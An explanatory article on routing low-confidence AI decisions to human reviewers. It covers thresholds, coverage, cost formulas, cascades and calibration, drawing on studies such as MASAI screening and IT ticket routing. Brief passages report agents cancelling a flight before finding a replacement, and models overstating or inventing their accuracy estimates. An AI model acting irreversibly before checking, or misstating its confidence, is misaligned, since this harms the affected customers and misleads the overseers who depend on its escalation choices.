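# Sending low-confidence AI decisions to people: thresholds, staffing, ownership of the queue, and the cost of unmarked uncertainty

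## What it means for an AI system to abstain and pass a case to a person

Organisations use AI systems to decide many similar cases, such as loan applications, insurance claims, medical images and hand-printed forms. A system may be accurate on most cases and poor on some, so organisations often have it decide only the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to human reviewers.

*Abstention* means the system declines to give a final decision on a case. *Deferral* is abstention followed by sending the case to a person. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" has abstained without deferring, because the question isn't passed to a person. An organisation that defers cases has to run a queue alongside the software, with staff to clear it and a rule for the days when they fall behind.

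### One application from arrival to answer

Suppose an office decides 10,000 applications in a ten-hour day. Each application is a form with a few attached documents. An AI system proposes a decision, such as approval, and gives a confidence estimate, which is its estimate of the chance that the proposal is right. If these estimates are good, about eight in ten of the proposals given 80% confidence should be right. *Calibration* is this agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right at that confidence.

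*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons a prediction can be doubtful, ambiguity and novelty. An application is ambiguous when the information on the form does not settle the decision. Two applicants with identical entries may deserve different decisions because the form has no box for the fact that distinguishes them, and more training data will not help. An application is novel when it is unlike anything in the training records. Many common models learn only the boundary between approval and refusal, not what a normal application looks like, so their confidence scores can reveal ambiguity but not novelty. A very unusual application may therefore get a high score and not be sent to a person.

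The system then compares its estimated chance of being right with a *confidence threshold*. If the estimate is at or above the threshold, the office automatically releases the decision and sends a letter. Otherwise, the system defers the application to a person. Raising the threshold sends more cases to people, and the right setting depends on the costs of errors and reviews.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, studied this kind of routing on clinical audits. An AI agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent finishes the audit and states its confidence, and the threshold then determines whether a clinician looks at the result. Because routing happens after the audit, the researchers could apply many thresholds to the same saved runs and see which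 results each would have sent to a clinician.

Two numbers describe the result of any threshold. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system decides by itself, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave both a formal definition. In its simplest form, let g be 1 when the system decides a case and 0 when it abstains, and let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then:

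coverage = mean of g over all cases

selective risk = mean of (loss × g) ÷ coverage

Selective risk is the share of errors among the cases a system decides, not among all the cases it receives. A system that decides ten cases in a thousand and gets one wrong has a selective risk of 10%, although it has made only one error in a thousand cases. A system can usually lower its selective risk by deciding fewer cases, so selective risk is hard to interpret without coverage, the share of cases decided, and the reverse is also true.

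The application at 80% falls below the office's threshold and joins the *review queue*, the deferred cases waiting for a reviewer. Its wait depends largely on *utilisation*, the rate at which deferred cases arrive divided by the rate at which all the reviewers together can clear them. Waits lengthen sharply as this ratio approaches one. The office may have promised a *service level*, a stated share of cases handled within a stated time, such as nine out of ten by the end of the day. The *queue owner* is the named person or team answerable for each case in the queue until someone decides it. If nobody decides the application in time, the *expiry default* takes effect, which could be automatic approval, automatic refusal or more waiting.

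Eventually a reviewer opens the file and decides. The decision goes back to the system, where it closes the case and can later help to check or retrain the model. The result is *selective feedback*, in which the true answer becomes known only for cases a person reviewed. Chatrath and colleagues note that in deployment nobody generally knows whether a result the system released by itself was right. The office therefore gathers evidence about the applications on which its model had low confidence and almost none about the far larger number released without review. The deferred cases may also be systematically harder, so a reviewer's record on ordinary files is a poor guide to how well they will judge these.

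### Policy refusals and universal approval

Research on language models often uses "abstention" more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as any refusal to answer, whether because of the query, the model or human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each. The question of when the film *Casino Royale* came out is ambiguous because more than one film has that title. A model has no knowledge of who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie* because no such novel exists. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock conflicts with human values.

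Unlike in the other two cases, a model given the lock-picking request might be able to write an excellent answer but declines because a rule forbids it, and more confidence would not change that. Abstention, as used here, means declining because of doubt, so it does not include policy refusals. The two require different work from a reviewer, who has to find the right answer in a doubtful case but judge whether the rule applies in a policy refusal. An office that puts both into one queue also can't tell from its deferral rate alone whether a rise comes from harder applications or a stricter rule.

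Deferral also differs from having a person approve every output. Under universal approval, coverage is zero because a person decides every case, and the workload grows with the number of cases, however confident the system is. Medicine has leaned toward universal approval. According to *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had, at the time of the paper, approved only a handful of machine-learning medical products for use without human supervision, all in low-risk settings, and clinicians were to oversee every use of the others. The paper proposes deferral as a middle ground, in which the algorithm handles the easy cases and passes the difficult ones to an expert.

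### What a system can do short of calling a person

Human review is expensive, and it is the wrong remedy for many doubtful cases. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, describe an assistant that gets three requests: to rewrite a meeting note, to state a supplier's current return policy, and to act on a customer's account. The assistant can rewrite the note without help. To state the return policy, it needs an up-to-date document. The account action may require an authorisation check and possibly a human decision.

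When a case is uncertain because a fact is missing, such as a payslip the applicant forgot to attach, the system can ask the applicant for it directly, since a reviewer could do no more. But it is hard for the system to tell a missing fact from other sources of doubt. *EARS* (2026), a paper on systems built from many AI agents, cites a benchmark called ConfuseBench on which language models struggled to identify the cause of their uncertainty. A model that mistakes another kind of doubt for a missing fact will send the applicant a pointless letter.

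The system can also look something up. This suits facts that change, such as prices or rules, but Abbas and colleagues warn that an outdated or badly matched document can produce a wrong answer that looks better supported because it cites a source.

A third option is to pass the case to a stronger model. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small models to choose, before attempting a problem, between solving it and handing it to a stronger system. Untrained models tend to overestimate what they can solve. One trained version chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could in fact solve, but it chose correctly on only 79.0% of the set. Attempting every problem would have been the correct choice 81.8% of the time. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct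 choice, chose correctly on 87.8%. Any scheme for deferral can fail as the first version did, by passing on the right number of cases but choosing the wrong ones.

A system that takes actions, rather than only giving answers, can abstain by blocking the action. For example, an assistant may be allowed to draft a letter explaining a refund but not to issue the refund without a separate check. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's tools along these lines into lookup tools, which only read; verify tools, which check a condition; and commit tools, which change something. The paper tests 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and stop on the other, a near-copy with a single planted flaw such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero on the pairs. The best model, Gemini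 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the scores describe the spring of 2026. An abstention has to come before the commit step to be useful, but some agents cancelled a flight, found no suitable replacement, and only then reported that the rebooking had failed.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

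The idea of abstaining began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem of statistical inference and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. In this literature, to "reject" a case means to leave it undecided, not to turn an applicant down. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and reject rates. The theory assumed that the designer knows the underlying probabilities exactly, but no office has that knowledge.

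By 1992 the American standards institute NIST had a working system that read hand-printed digits with 96% accuracy and marked doubtful characters for a human transcriber. Garris and Wilson (1992) describe it in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*. They compared two ways of picking the doubtful characters: a fixed threshold on the classifier's strongest output, and a second neural network trained on all the outputs. They expected the second network to do better, but in their tests it did not. They also acknowledged that the more characters the machine rejects, the more characters people must key in by hand, which is the work the machine was meant to reduce.

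El-Yaniv and Wiener later adopted the term "selective classification", a form of selective prediction, and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage. They showed that, under some conditions, even a simple linear classifier must reject every case to guarantee zero errors. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the method to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. The user sets a tolerable risk, and the classifier rejects as many cases as it must to meet that risk with high probability.

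All of this work looks at the machine and treats whatever happens after a rejection as a fixed cost. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that the person who gets the case may be good at some cases and bad at others. Their example is a model that detects melanoma and does badly on an unpigmented form of the disease. A simple reject option would pass those cases to the doctor. If the doctor does even worse on them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues called their alternative *learning to defer*, and the change to the mathematics is small. Let s be 1 when the model passes a case and 0 when it decides. Training minimises a sum over all cases:

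reject option: (1 − s) × model's loss + s × fixed penalty

learning to defer: (1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss on that case

If the person's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for someone who never errs, the second line reduces to the first. The reject option is therefore the special case in which the reviewer's particular strengths make no difference. It is less certain that accounting for those strengths helps in practice. Madras and colleagues found gains in accuracy and fairness, but they used simulated decision-makers because data on real ones were hard to obtain. An organisation that wants to use the method needs some record of how its reviewers, or people like them, decide.

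### The invented office in figures

The office uses the older scheme, with one threshold on the model's confidence. All its figures are made up:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Applications in a ten-hour day | 10,000 |
| Share the model defers | 6% (600 applications) |
| Model's error rate on the cases it decides | 1% |
| Error rate the model would have on the cases it defers | 20% |
| Time per review | 5 minutes |
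| Wages per review | $4 ($48 an hour) |
| Reviewers' error rate on the cases they get | 3% |
| Cost of a wrong decision | $100 |

Coverage is 94% and selective risk is 1%, so 94 of the 9,400 decisions the office releases automatically each day are wrong. If the model also decided the other 600 applications, 6% of the total, it would make 120 more errors, bringing its total to 214. A random 600 would contain about 13 of those errors. Reviewing the 600 takes 50 hours a day, compared with about 833 hours if people had to approve all 10,000.

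The example is attractive largely because its errors are concentrated in a small share of cases, and real systems vary in how concentrated their errors are. In the clinical audits of Chatrath and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet the same reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Those shares depend on assumptions about how often reviewers succeed, but accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

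### Who bears the cost of doubt

The office's accounts show the $4 it pays for each review but not the days applicants wait while their files are in the queue, so this delay is easy to overlook. Abbas and colleagues count review, retries and failures alongside computing as costs of a deployment, and they point out that a human checker can reduce severe failures but still make the system too slow to use.

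Lowering the threshold saves wages and shortens the queue, but it also releases more wrong decisions, and the people who receive them bear the consequences. Garris and Wilson saw this in data entry, where a misread character that the reject mechanism misses enters the records unnoticed. Some products have no queue and rely on a *uniform interface*, a display that shows well-founded and doubtful outputs in the same way, so users must find the errors themselves. The office's automatic decisions are similarly unmarked, and the 94 applicants with a wrong decision get the same kind of letter as the 9,306 with a right one.

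## Choosing the confidence threshold and counting what routing saves

The office could prevent some of its 94 wrong automatic decisions by raising the confidence threshold, but every extra application it defers costs $4 to review. The best threshold is where one more review costs as much as it saves.

### Deriving the rule

Take a single application, and let p be the model's chance of being right about it. If the office releases the model's decision, the expected cost is (1 − p) × error cost. At 80% confidence and $100 an error, that comes to $20. If the office defers the application to a reviewer who never errs, it pays $4 for the review and nothing else. Deferral is cheaper whenever

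(1 − p) × error cost > review cost

which rearranges to

p < 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost)

With the office's figures, the threshold is 1 − 4/100, or 0.96. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in *Act or Escalate?* (2026) that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the confidence estimates are calibrated. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so an office with $40 reviews and $1,000 errors should also use 0.96.

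Real reviewers make mistakes. Let q be the reviewer's chance of getting the case wrong. Deferral now costs the review plus q × error cost, and the office should defer when

(1 − p) × error cost > review cost + q × error cost

p < 1 − q − (review cost ÷ error cost)

The office's reviewers are wrong on 3% of the cases they get, so its threshold falls to 0.93. Releasing a decision on an application at 95% confidence has an expected cost of $5. Sending it to a perfect reviewer would cost $4, but sending it to the actual reviewers costs $7 ($4 in wages and $3 in expected errors), so the office should release it.

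The second formula also caps the threshold at 1 − q, which is 0.97 here, however expensive errors become. Above that confidence, the model is more likely to be right than the reviewer, so a manager who raises the threshold to 0.99 pays for some reviews that add errors.

Both formulas assume that the model's confidence is accurate. If the model overstates its confidence by five percentage points, a threshold of 0.93 releases some applications whose decisions have only a 0.88 chance of being correct. The second formula also assumes that reviewers' error rate is fixed, though it may change with the mix of cases and the workload.

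### The day's bill

The office can now compare a day of full automation with a day on which it defers 6% of applications:

| | Automate everything | Defer 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 214 × $100 = $21,400 | 94 × $100 = $9,400 |
| Reviews | none | 600 × $4 = $2,400 |
| Reviewers' errors | none | 18 × $100 = $1,800 |
| Total | $21,400 | $13,600 |

Routing saves $7,800 a day and cuts wrong decisions from 214 to 112. Having people decide all 10,000 applications would cost $40,000 in wages, so it would be the most expensive choice even if they never made a mistake.

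On average, deferring an application saves $13, which is the $20 expected cost of releasing it minus the $7 cost of deferring it. The office can't set its threshold from this average, because the savings shrink as confidence rises. Deferring an application at 92% confidence saves only $1, and deferring one at 94% loses $1. An office can therefore save thousands of dollars a day and still defer too many cases or too few, so it has to look at the cases near the threshold to find out whether the threshold is right.

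The $4 covers only the five minutes a reviewer spends on a file, and the office must also pay reviewers for time when no file is waiting. Even so, deferring these 600 applications saves money as long as a review costs less than $17.

The cost of an error is usually harder to estimate than the cost of a review, and it changes the answer more. Here are the same 600 deferrals with three different error costs:

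| Cost of an error | Threshold, perfect reviewer | Threshold, reviewer wrong 3% of the time | Automate everything | Defer the same 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.80 | 0.77 | $4,280 | $4,640 |
| $100 | 0.96 | 0.93 | $21,400 | $13,600 |
| $1,000 | 0.996 | 0.966 | $214,000 | $114,400 |

If an error costs $20, routing 600 applications a day loses $360, because the reviews cost $2,400 and prevent 102 errors worth $2,040. The office should lower its threshold to 0.77 and review only the most doubtful applications. If an error costs $1,000, routing the same 600 saves $99,600 a day, and the office should raise its threshold to 0.966 and review more. The number of extra reviews depends on how many applications have a confidence between 0.93 and 0.966, which could be many if the model gives most applications high confidence. The 600 reviews break even when an error costs about $23.50, so an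 office that is sure its errors cost more than that can start routing before it has an exact figure.

### When errors have different costs

In most offices, some errors cost more than others. A wrong decision might cost $20 on a small loan and $1,000 on a large one. If the office uses a single threshold of 0.93, it defers a small application at 90% confidence, although releasing it has an expected cost of $2 and deferring it costs $4.60. It also releases a large application at 95% confidence, although releasing it has an expected cost of $50 and deferring it would cost $34. Each application needs a threshold calculated from its own error cost.

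A wrong approval costs the office money, but most of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the applicant. If the office counts only its own losses, the formula will set a low threshold for proposed refusals, and doubtful ones will go out without review. Before calculating the threshold, the office has to decide whether to count the applicant's loss. It also needs to know how often reviewers make each kind of mistake. Reviewers who lean towards approval will catch many wrong refusals but miss many wrong approvals.

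Some harms have no defensible price. Abbas and colleagues say an organisation can price a refund issued by mistake, but can only rank a severe clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data by severity. Adding a severity score to a sum of dollars would give a number with no meaningful unit, so they set a limit on the probability of each harm that can't be priced and compare costs only among systems that stay within every limit. A limit can require more reviews than the cost rule would. Review can also fail to meet the limit. For example, if reviewers get 3% of a class of cases wrong, sending them the whole class won't bring its error rate down to 1%.

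An organization with many thresholds to set could instead tell a language model what errors and reviews cost and let it choose when to call a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well eight models do this, using records of human decisions such as those on loan applications and hotel bookings. Each model received a case and the accuracy of a simple prediction rule on similar cases. It then made a prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

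When the researchers gave no costs, the models acted as if they had very different thresholds. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, did so at 91%. The researchers then told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes the right threshold 75%. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 75.8%, and to 87.1% when it also reasoned more.

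Training on worked examples was more effective. Qwen3.5-9B then made almost no mistakes, even on a kind of case left out of its training. But the prompt contained the accuracy figure, so the model only had to read a number and do the arithmetic. When the researchers removed the figure, the model made up accuracy estimates and its score fell to about 84%. An organisation can avoid much of this trouble by having the model report its confidence and using ordinary software to compare it with the threshold.

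### Trying a stronger model before a person

A deferred application costs the office $7, counting wages and reviewers' errors, and a second opinion from a stronger model may cost only a few cents. Many systems therefore use a chain, often called a cascade, in which a small model tries first, a larger model tries the cases the small one passes on, and a person gets whatever remains. The expected cost of a case is then

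c₁ + P(larger model tries) × c₂ + P(person reviews) × review cost + P(final decision is wrong) × error cost

Here c₁ is the cost of running and checking the small model, which the office pays on every case, and c₂ is the corresponding cost for the larger model.

Suppose the larger model costs 10 cents per application and decides 300 of the office's 600 doubtful applications, with an error rate of 2%. Running it on all 600 costs $60, its six errors cost $600, and sending the other 300 to people costs $2,100. The total is $2,760, against $4,200 for sending all 600 to people. The saving depends on whether the larger model's confidence scores identify the 300 it can handle. Its answers need to meet the same 0.93 threshold, since a decision with a 7% chance of being wrong costs as much on average as a review. The remaining 300 are also likely to be the hardest, so the reviewers may get more than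 3% of them wrong.

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built such a chain from two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They tested it on two sets of multiple-choice school science questions and two of medical exam questions. In the version that worked best on the science questions, the larger model read the small model's answer and judged whether it was correct. The probability it gave to "yes", adjusted using 100 sample questions, was the confidence score. This check costs less than having the larger model write its own answer, because reading text is cheaper than generating it.

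The researchers measured how much accuracy the chain gained for each unit of extra computing, compared with using the larger model on everything. The gain per unit was 118% higher on the easier science set and 38% higher on the harder one. On both medical sets, the difference was within the margin of error. Having the small model check its own answers showed no clear benefit on any of the four sets.

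In a second experiment, the chain could also pass questions to a person, and it adjusted its thresholds as the answers came back. Over 1,000 questions, the researchers added up penalties for errors, computing and handovers. The chain's total penalty was lower than either model's alone on three of the four question sets. On MedQA, a set of American medical board questions, the gain was unclear, probably because the confidence estimates were poor.

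The "person" in this experiment was the answer key, so the results leave out reviewers' errors. The chain called on this person when its confidence estimate was unsteady, which is not the same as low. It could therefore release an answer for which the larger model had a steady confidence estimate of 50%. In the office, releasing such an answer would have an expected cost of $50, while a review would cost $7.

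### A test on IT support tickets

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) applies the cost rule to 47,837 tickets in which employees asked for help with hardware, access and similar matters. The system assigns each ticket to one of eight categories or passes it to a human triager. A correct automatic route costs 0, human triage costs 1 and a wrong route costs 5, because someone still has to triage the ticket after a delay. The break-even confidence is therefore 1 − 1/5, or 0.80.

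Gupta trained a logistic regression classifier on the words in each ticket, using 70% of the data. He compared five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 on another 10%. The threshold with the lowest cost was 0.60, which he then tested once on the remaining 9,567 tickets. Choosing the threshold on separate data matters because the best of several thresholds on any one sample usually looks slightly better than it is.

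Letting the classifier leave low-confidence tickets to people, instead of routing every ticket itself, cut the average cost per ticket from 0.763 to 0.472, a reduction of 38.1% (95% confidence interval 35.7% to 40.4%). The classifier routed 70.5% of the tickets by itself and got 95.0% of those right. Wrong routes fell from 15.3% of all tickets to 3.5%. Sending every ticket to a person would have cost 1 per ticket.

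The best threshold was 0.60, although the formula gives 0.80, because the classifier's scores understated how often it was right. Gupta's published figures imply that it was right on about 85% of the tickets it scored between 0.60 and 0.70, and on about 73% of those it scored between 0.50 and 0.60. Its real chance of being right therefore crossed the 80% that the formula requires at a score of roughly 0.60. Using 0.80 on the raw scores would have saved 27.2% instead of 38.1%.

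Gupta also tried sixteen combinations of triage and error costs. In fourteen, his chosen threshold cost less than either routing everything or deferring everything. In another, triage cost as much as a wrong route, so there was no reason to defer. In the last, the chosen threshold cost 0.2% more than the better of the two simple policies. With the cost of triage fixed at 1, the chosen threshold was 0.39 when a wrong route cost 2 and 0.79 when it cost 20.

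The costs are illustrative, and the study assumes that human triagers never misroute a ticket. The second assumption doesn't matter much. If triagers misrouted 3% of their tickets, the saving would still be about 32%. They would have to misroute about one in five before abstaining cost as much as routing everything.

The four language models in the study did far worse. The best setup, Claude Haiku 4.5 with a few examples, classified 47.7% of a 1,000-ticket sample correctly, compared with 87.9% for the best trained classifier. Gupta tested each language model with and without examples, adjusted its confidence scores using tickets with known answers, and applied the 0.80 threshold. Seven of the eight setups sent every ticket to a person, and the eighth routed only 19 itself. These results are a poor guide to what language models can do on such work, since the models were given at most 24 examples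 and no definitions of vague categories such as "Miscellaneous". But the rule worked as intended, because it kept systems that were wrong more than half the time from routing almost any tickets by themselves.

### Field evidence from breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI-supported breast screening with real patients and working radiologists. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which an AI score determined how many radiologists read it. The AI does not decide any case alone, so its coverage is zero.

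The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The score estimates the risk of cancer, not the AI's confidence in its answer, so the second reading went to the examinations most likely to show cancer, regardless of the AI's confidence. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images, and the radiologists decided which women to recall for further tests.

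Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that 7.2% of examinations in the AI group scored 10. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in that group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. They referred about the same share of cases to a joint discussion (3.8% with AI and 3.7% without), so the saved work did not simply move into meetings. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with almost the same false-positive rate (1.5% and 1.4%).

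Because most images had only one reader, radiologists might still have missed cancers that appeared later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the trial's latest publication, therefore reports interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one, or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

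ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the interval-cancer result as a 12% reduction. The trial doesn't establish that. Its aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it succeeded, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. What the result does support is that radiologists can do far fewer readings without a large rise in missed cancers.

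Routing lowered the workload by removing the second reading from most images. It may not explain the extra cancers found, because the radiologists also saw the AI's scores and marks, and the trial didn't test these separately from routing. It is also unclear whether the programme saves money, which Hernström and colleagues say depends on the price of the AI system. Their economic analysis was still under way. All the evidence comes from one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with radiologists who were mostly experienced. A much larger trial in England is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

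The MASAI results also suggest caution about letting the system decide alone. It flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9%. Automatic recall would have brought back about 400 more women from this small group.

Another trial, with 31,301 women, did let the AI declare low-risk examinations normal by itself, according to the French Institut national du cancer. Radiologists also did the standard double reading of the same examinations for comparison. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the workload fell by more than 60% and cancer detection rose by over 15%. But recalls also rose by around 14%, so some of the time saved on reading images would go to examining more women.

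## How well a system knows when it is likely to be wrong

The office's threshold of 0.93 works as intended only if the model is right on 93% of the applications to which it gives a confidence of 0.93. Suppose it is right on only 88% of them. The office releases these decisions without review, at an expected error cost of $12 each. A review would have cost $7 in all, so the office loses $5 per application. The loss doesn't show up in its accounts, because nobody checks the decisions it releases.

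Understated confidence also costs money. If a model's confidence score is 0.92 on applications it gets right 97% of the time, the office pays $7 for each review to avoid an expected cost of $3. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more.

Besides being well calibrated, a useful confidence score must be lower on wrong decisions than on right ones. The office's model would be right on 97.86% of all 10,000 applications. If it gave every application a confidence of 0.9786, its calibration would be perfect, but the office would release every decision, including the 120 errors it now sends to reviewers.

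### Where a confidence score comes from

**Class probabilities.** A classifier that chooses between approval and refusal computes a raw score for each and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of approval = e^(approval score) ÷ (e^(approval score) + e^(refusal score))

Raw scores of 2.6 for approval and 0 for refusal give approval a probability of 0.93. The larger of the two probabilities serves as the confidence, which requires no extra computation. But training pushes the raw scores apart on examples the model has already seen, so this confidence is often too high on new ones, although it was too low for Gupta's ticket classifier. The two probabilities must also add up to one, so an application unlike anything in the training data can get 0.99 for approval just because refusal fits even worse.

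**Token probabilities.** A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, which can be used as a confidence score. Other scores use the average or lowest token probability. The product tends to fall as answers get longer, so twenty tokens at 0.99 each give 0.82, although no single token was in doubt. It also falls when the same decision can be worded in several ways. If "approve" and "accept" each get half the probability, either answer scores only 0.5. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) makes a more general objection to reading confidence from entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model can be wrong with low entropy and right with high entropy, so learning what a given value implies requires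 cases with known answers.

**Agreement among repeated answers.** The system puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in how it generates each answer, and counts how often the answers agree. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing. If p is the share of answers in each group, then

semantic entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all groups)

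Ten matching answers give a score of 0, a split of nine to one gives 0.33 and an even split gives 0.69. Comparing answers this way exposes some invented ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different wrong titles for one researcher's PhD dissertation. The method can't expose an error the model repeats every time, and generating the extra answers multiplies the computing bill. The scale is also coarse. With ten answers, the only shares of agreement near the office's threshold are 0.9 and 1.0, so a threshold of 0.93 would require all ten to agree.

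**Stated confidence** is the model's answer when the system asks how sure it is, given in words or as a percentage. Any language model can be asked, even one whose provider hides the token probabilities. But the answer is just more generated text, and ordinary training does little to tie it to how often the model is right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which stated confidence performed poorly or failed to carry over to new tasks, and another in which further training improved it.

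A second model can read the case, and sometimes the first model's proposed answer, and estimate the chance that the first model is right. It may be a full language model or a small classifier, called a probe, that reads the first model's internal activity. If it is trained on enough cases with known answers, it can learn where the first model does badly, such as on self-employed applicants. It goes out of date when the first model changes, and the two may make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same records.

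Yang and colleagues compared several of these signals on mathematics problems, using a small model that had to solve each problem or pass it on. They scored the choices with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to solving and passing on. Signals taken from the question alone scored at most 0.57. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76. With five answers to compare, agreement scored 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75, so the four extra answers added almost nothing. A model trained by reinforcement learning to judge itself in advance scored 0.80 and used only about 151 tokens.

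Training a model to judge its own ability can reduce that ability. When Yang and colleagues trained models to output only "solve" or "delegate", the models kept on average 33.7% of their mathematical ability and 19.9% of their scientific ability. The training labels then reflected skills the models no longer had. Reinforcement learning left their ability intact. Probes and small add-on modules avoid the problem because they leave the original model mostly or wholly unchanged, but they judged its ability less accurately.

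### Eight models choosing when to escalate

Many systems built on language models have no explicit confidence score. The model itself decides whether to act or refer the decision to a person, so its threshold has to be inferred from its behaviour. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju developed a way to measure that threshold.

The study used four main tasks: predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer had rated higher. A fifth task, on whom a driverless car should save in a crash, was a side check. The study tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. On the loan task, an answer counted as right if it matched the lender's recorded decision, so the results don't show whether the loan was sound.

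Each case came with an accuracy statement, such as "when the applicant has a FICO score above 700, 91% of applications were approved". The researchers ran 250 cases for each condition, or 50 when the model reasoned at length. They plotted the escalation rate against accuracy, fitted a straight line, and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
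|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A value above 100% means that the fitted line stays above half even at perfect accuracy. The line is only a rough summary, since some models' escalation rates rose and fell irregularly, but the gaps are still too large to ignore. An office that let GPT-5-mini choose without telling it the costs could expect it to act on many cases at 60% accuracy. If an error costs $100, each of those cases would have an expected cost of $40. Caution did not vary consistently with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT model was much less cautious than the smaller one.

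The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy. They removed the accuracy statement, measured how often the model escalated, and found the stated accuracy that had previously produced the same rate. By this indirect measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The average self-estimate ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Mixtral, the most overconfident model, was also one of the quickest to escalate.

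GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average. It estimated its accuracy at 80%, and its actual accuracy was 78%. But its estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxicity condition, and an organisation that checked only the average would have missed both errors.

Telling a model how serious errors were did not always help. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation barely changed its share of correct choices, which went from 62.0% to 63.9%. Longer reasoning alone left the share at 61.9%, because the model predicted better but also escalated less. Combining the two raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini improved with the statement alone, so the claim in the paper's introduction that the statement has no effect by itself is too strong.

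The near-perfect results after training came from examples that spelled out the arithmetic. For instance, if the stated accuracy is 80% and an error costs four times as much as escalation, the expected cost of acting is 20% × 4 = 0.8. Escalating costs 1, so the model should act. Without the accuracy figure, the trained model usually made up one between 75% and 85%. It chose correctly 84% of the time on average, but that average includes cases where errors cost so much more than escalation that almost any guess leads to the right choice. At a cost ratio of four, where the estimate matters, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

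### Questions that have no answer

In the tasks above, every case had a recorded answer. An office also gets applications that nobody could decide as submitted, because a page is missing or two documents contradict each other. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to test language models on questions like these. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given.

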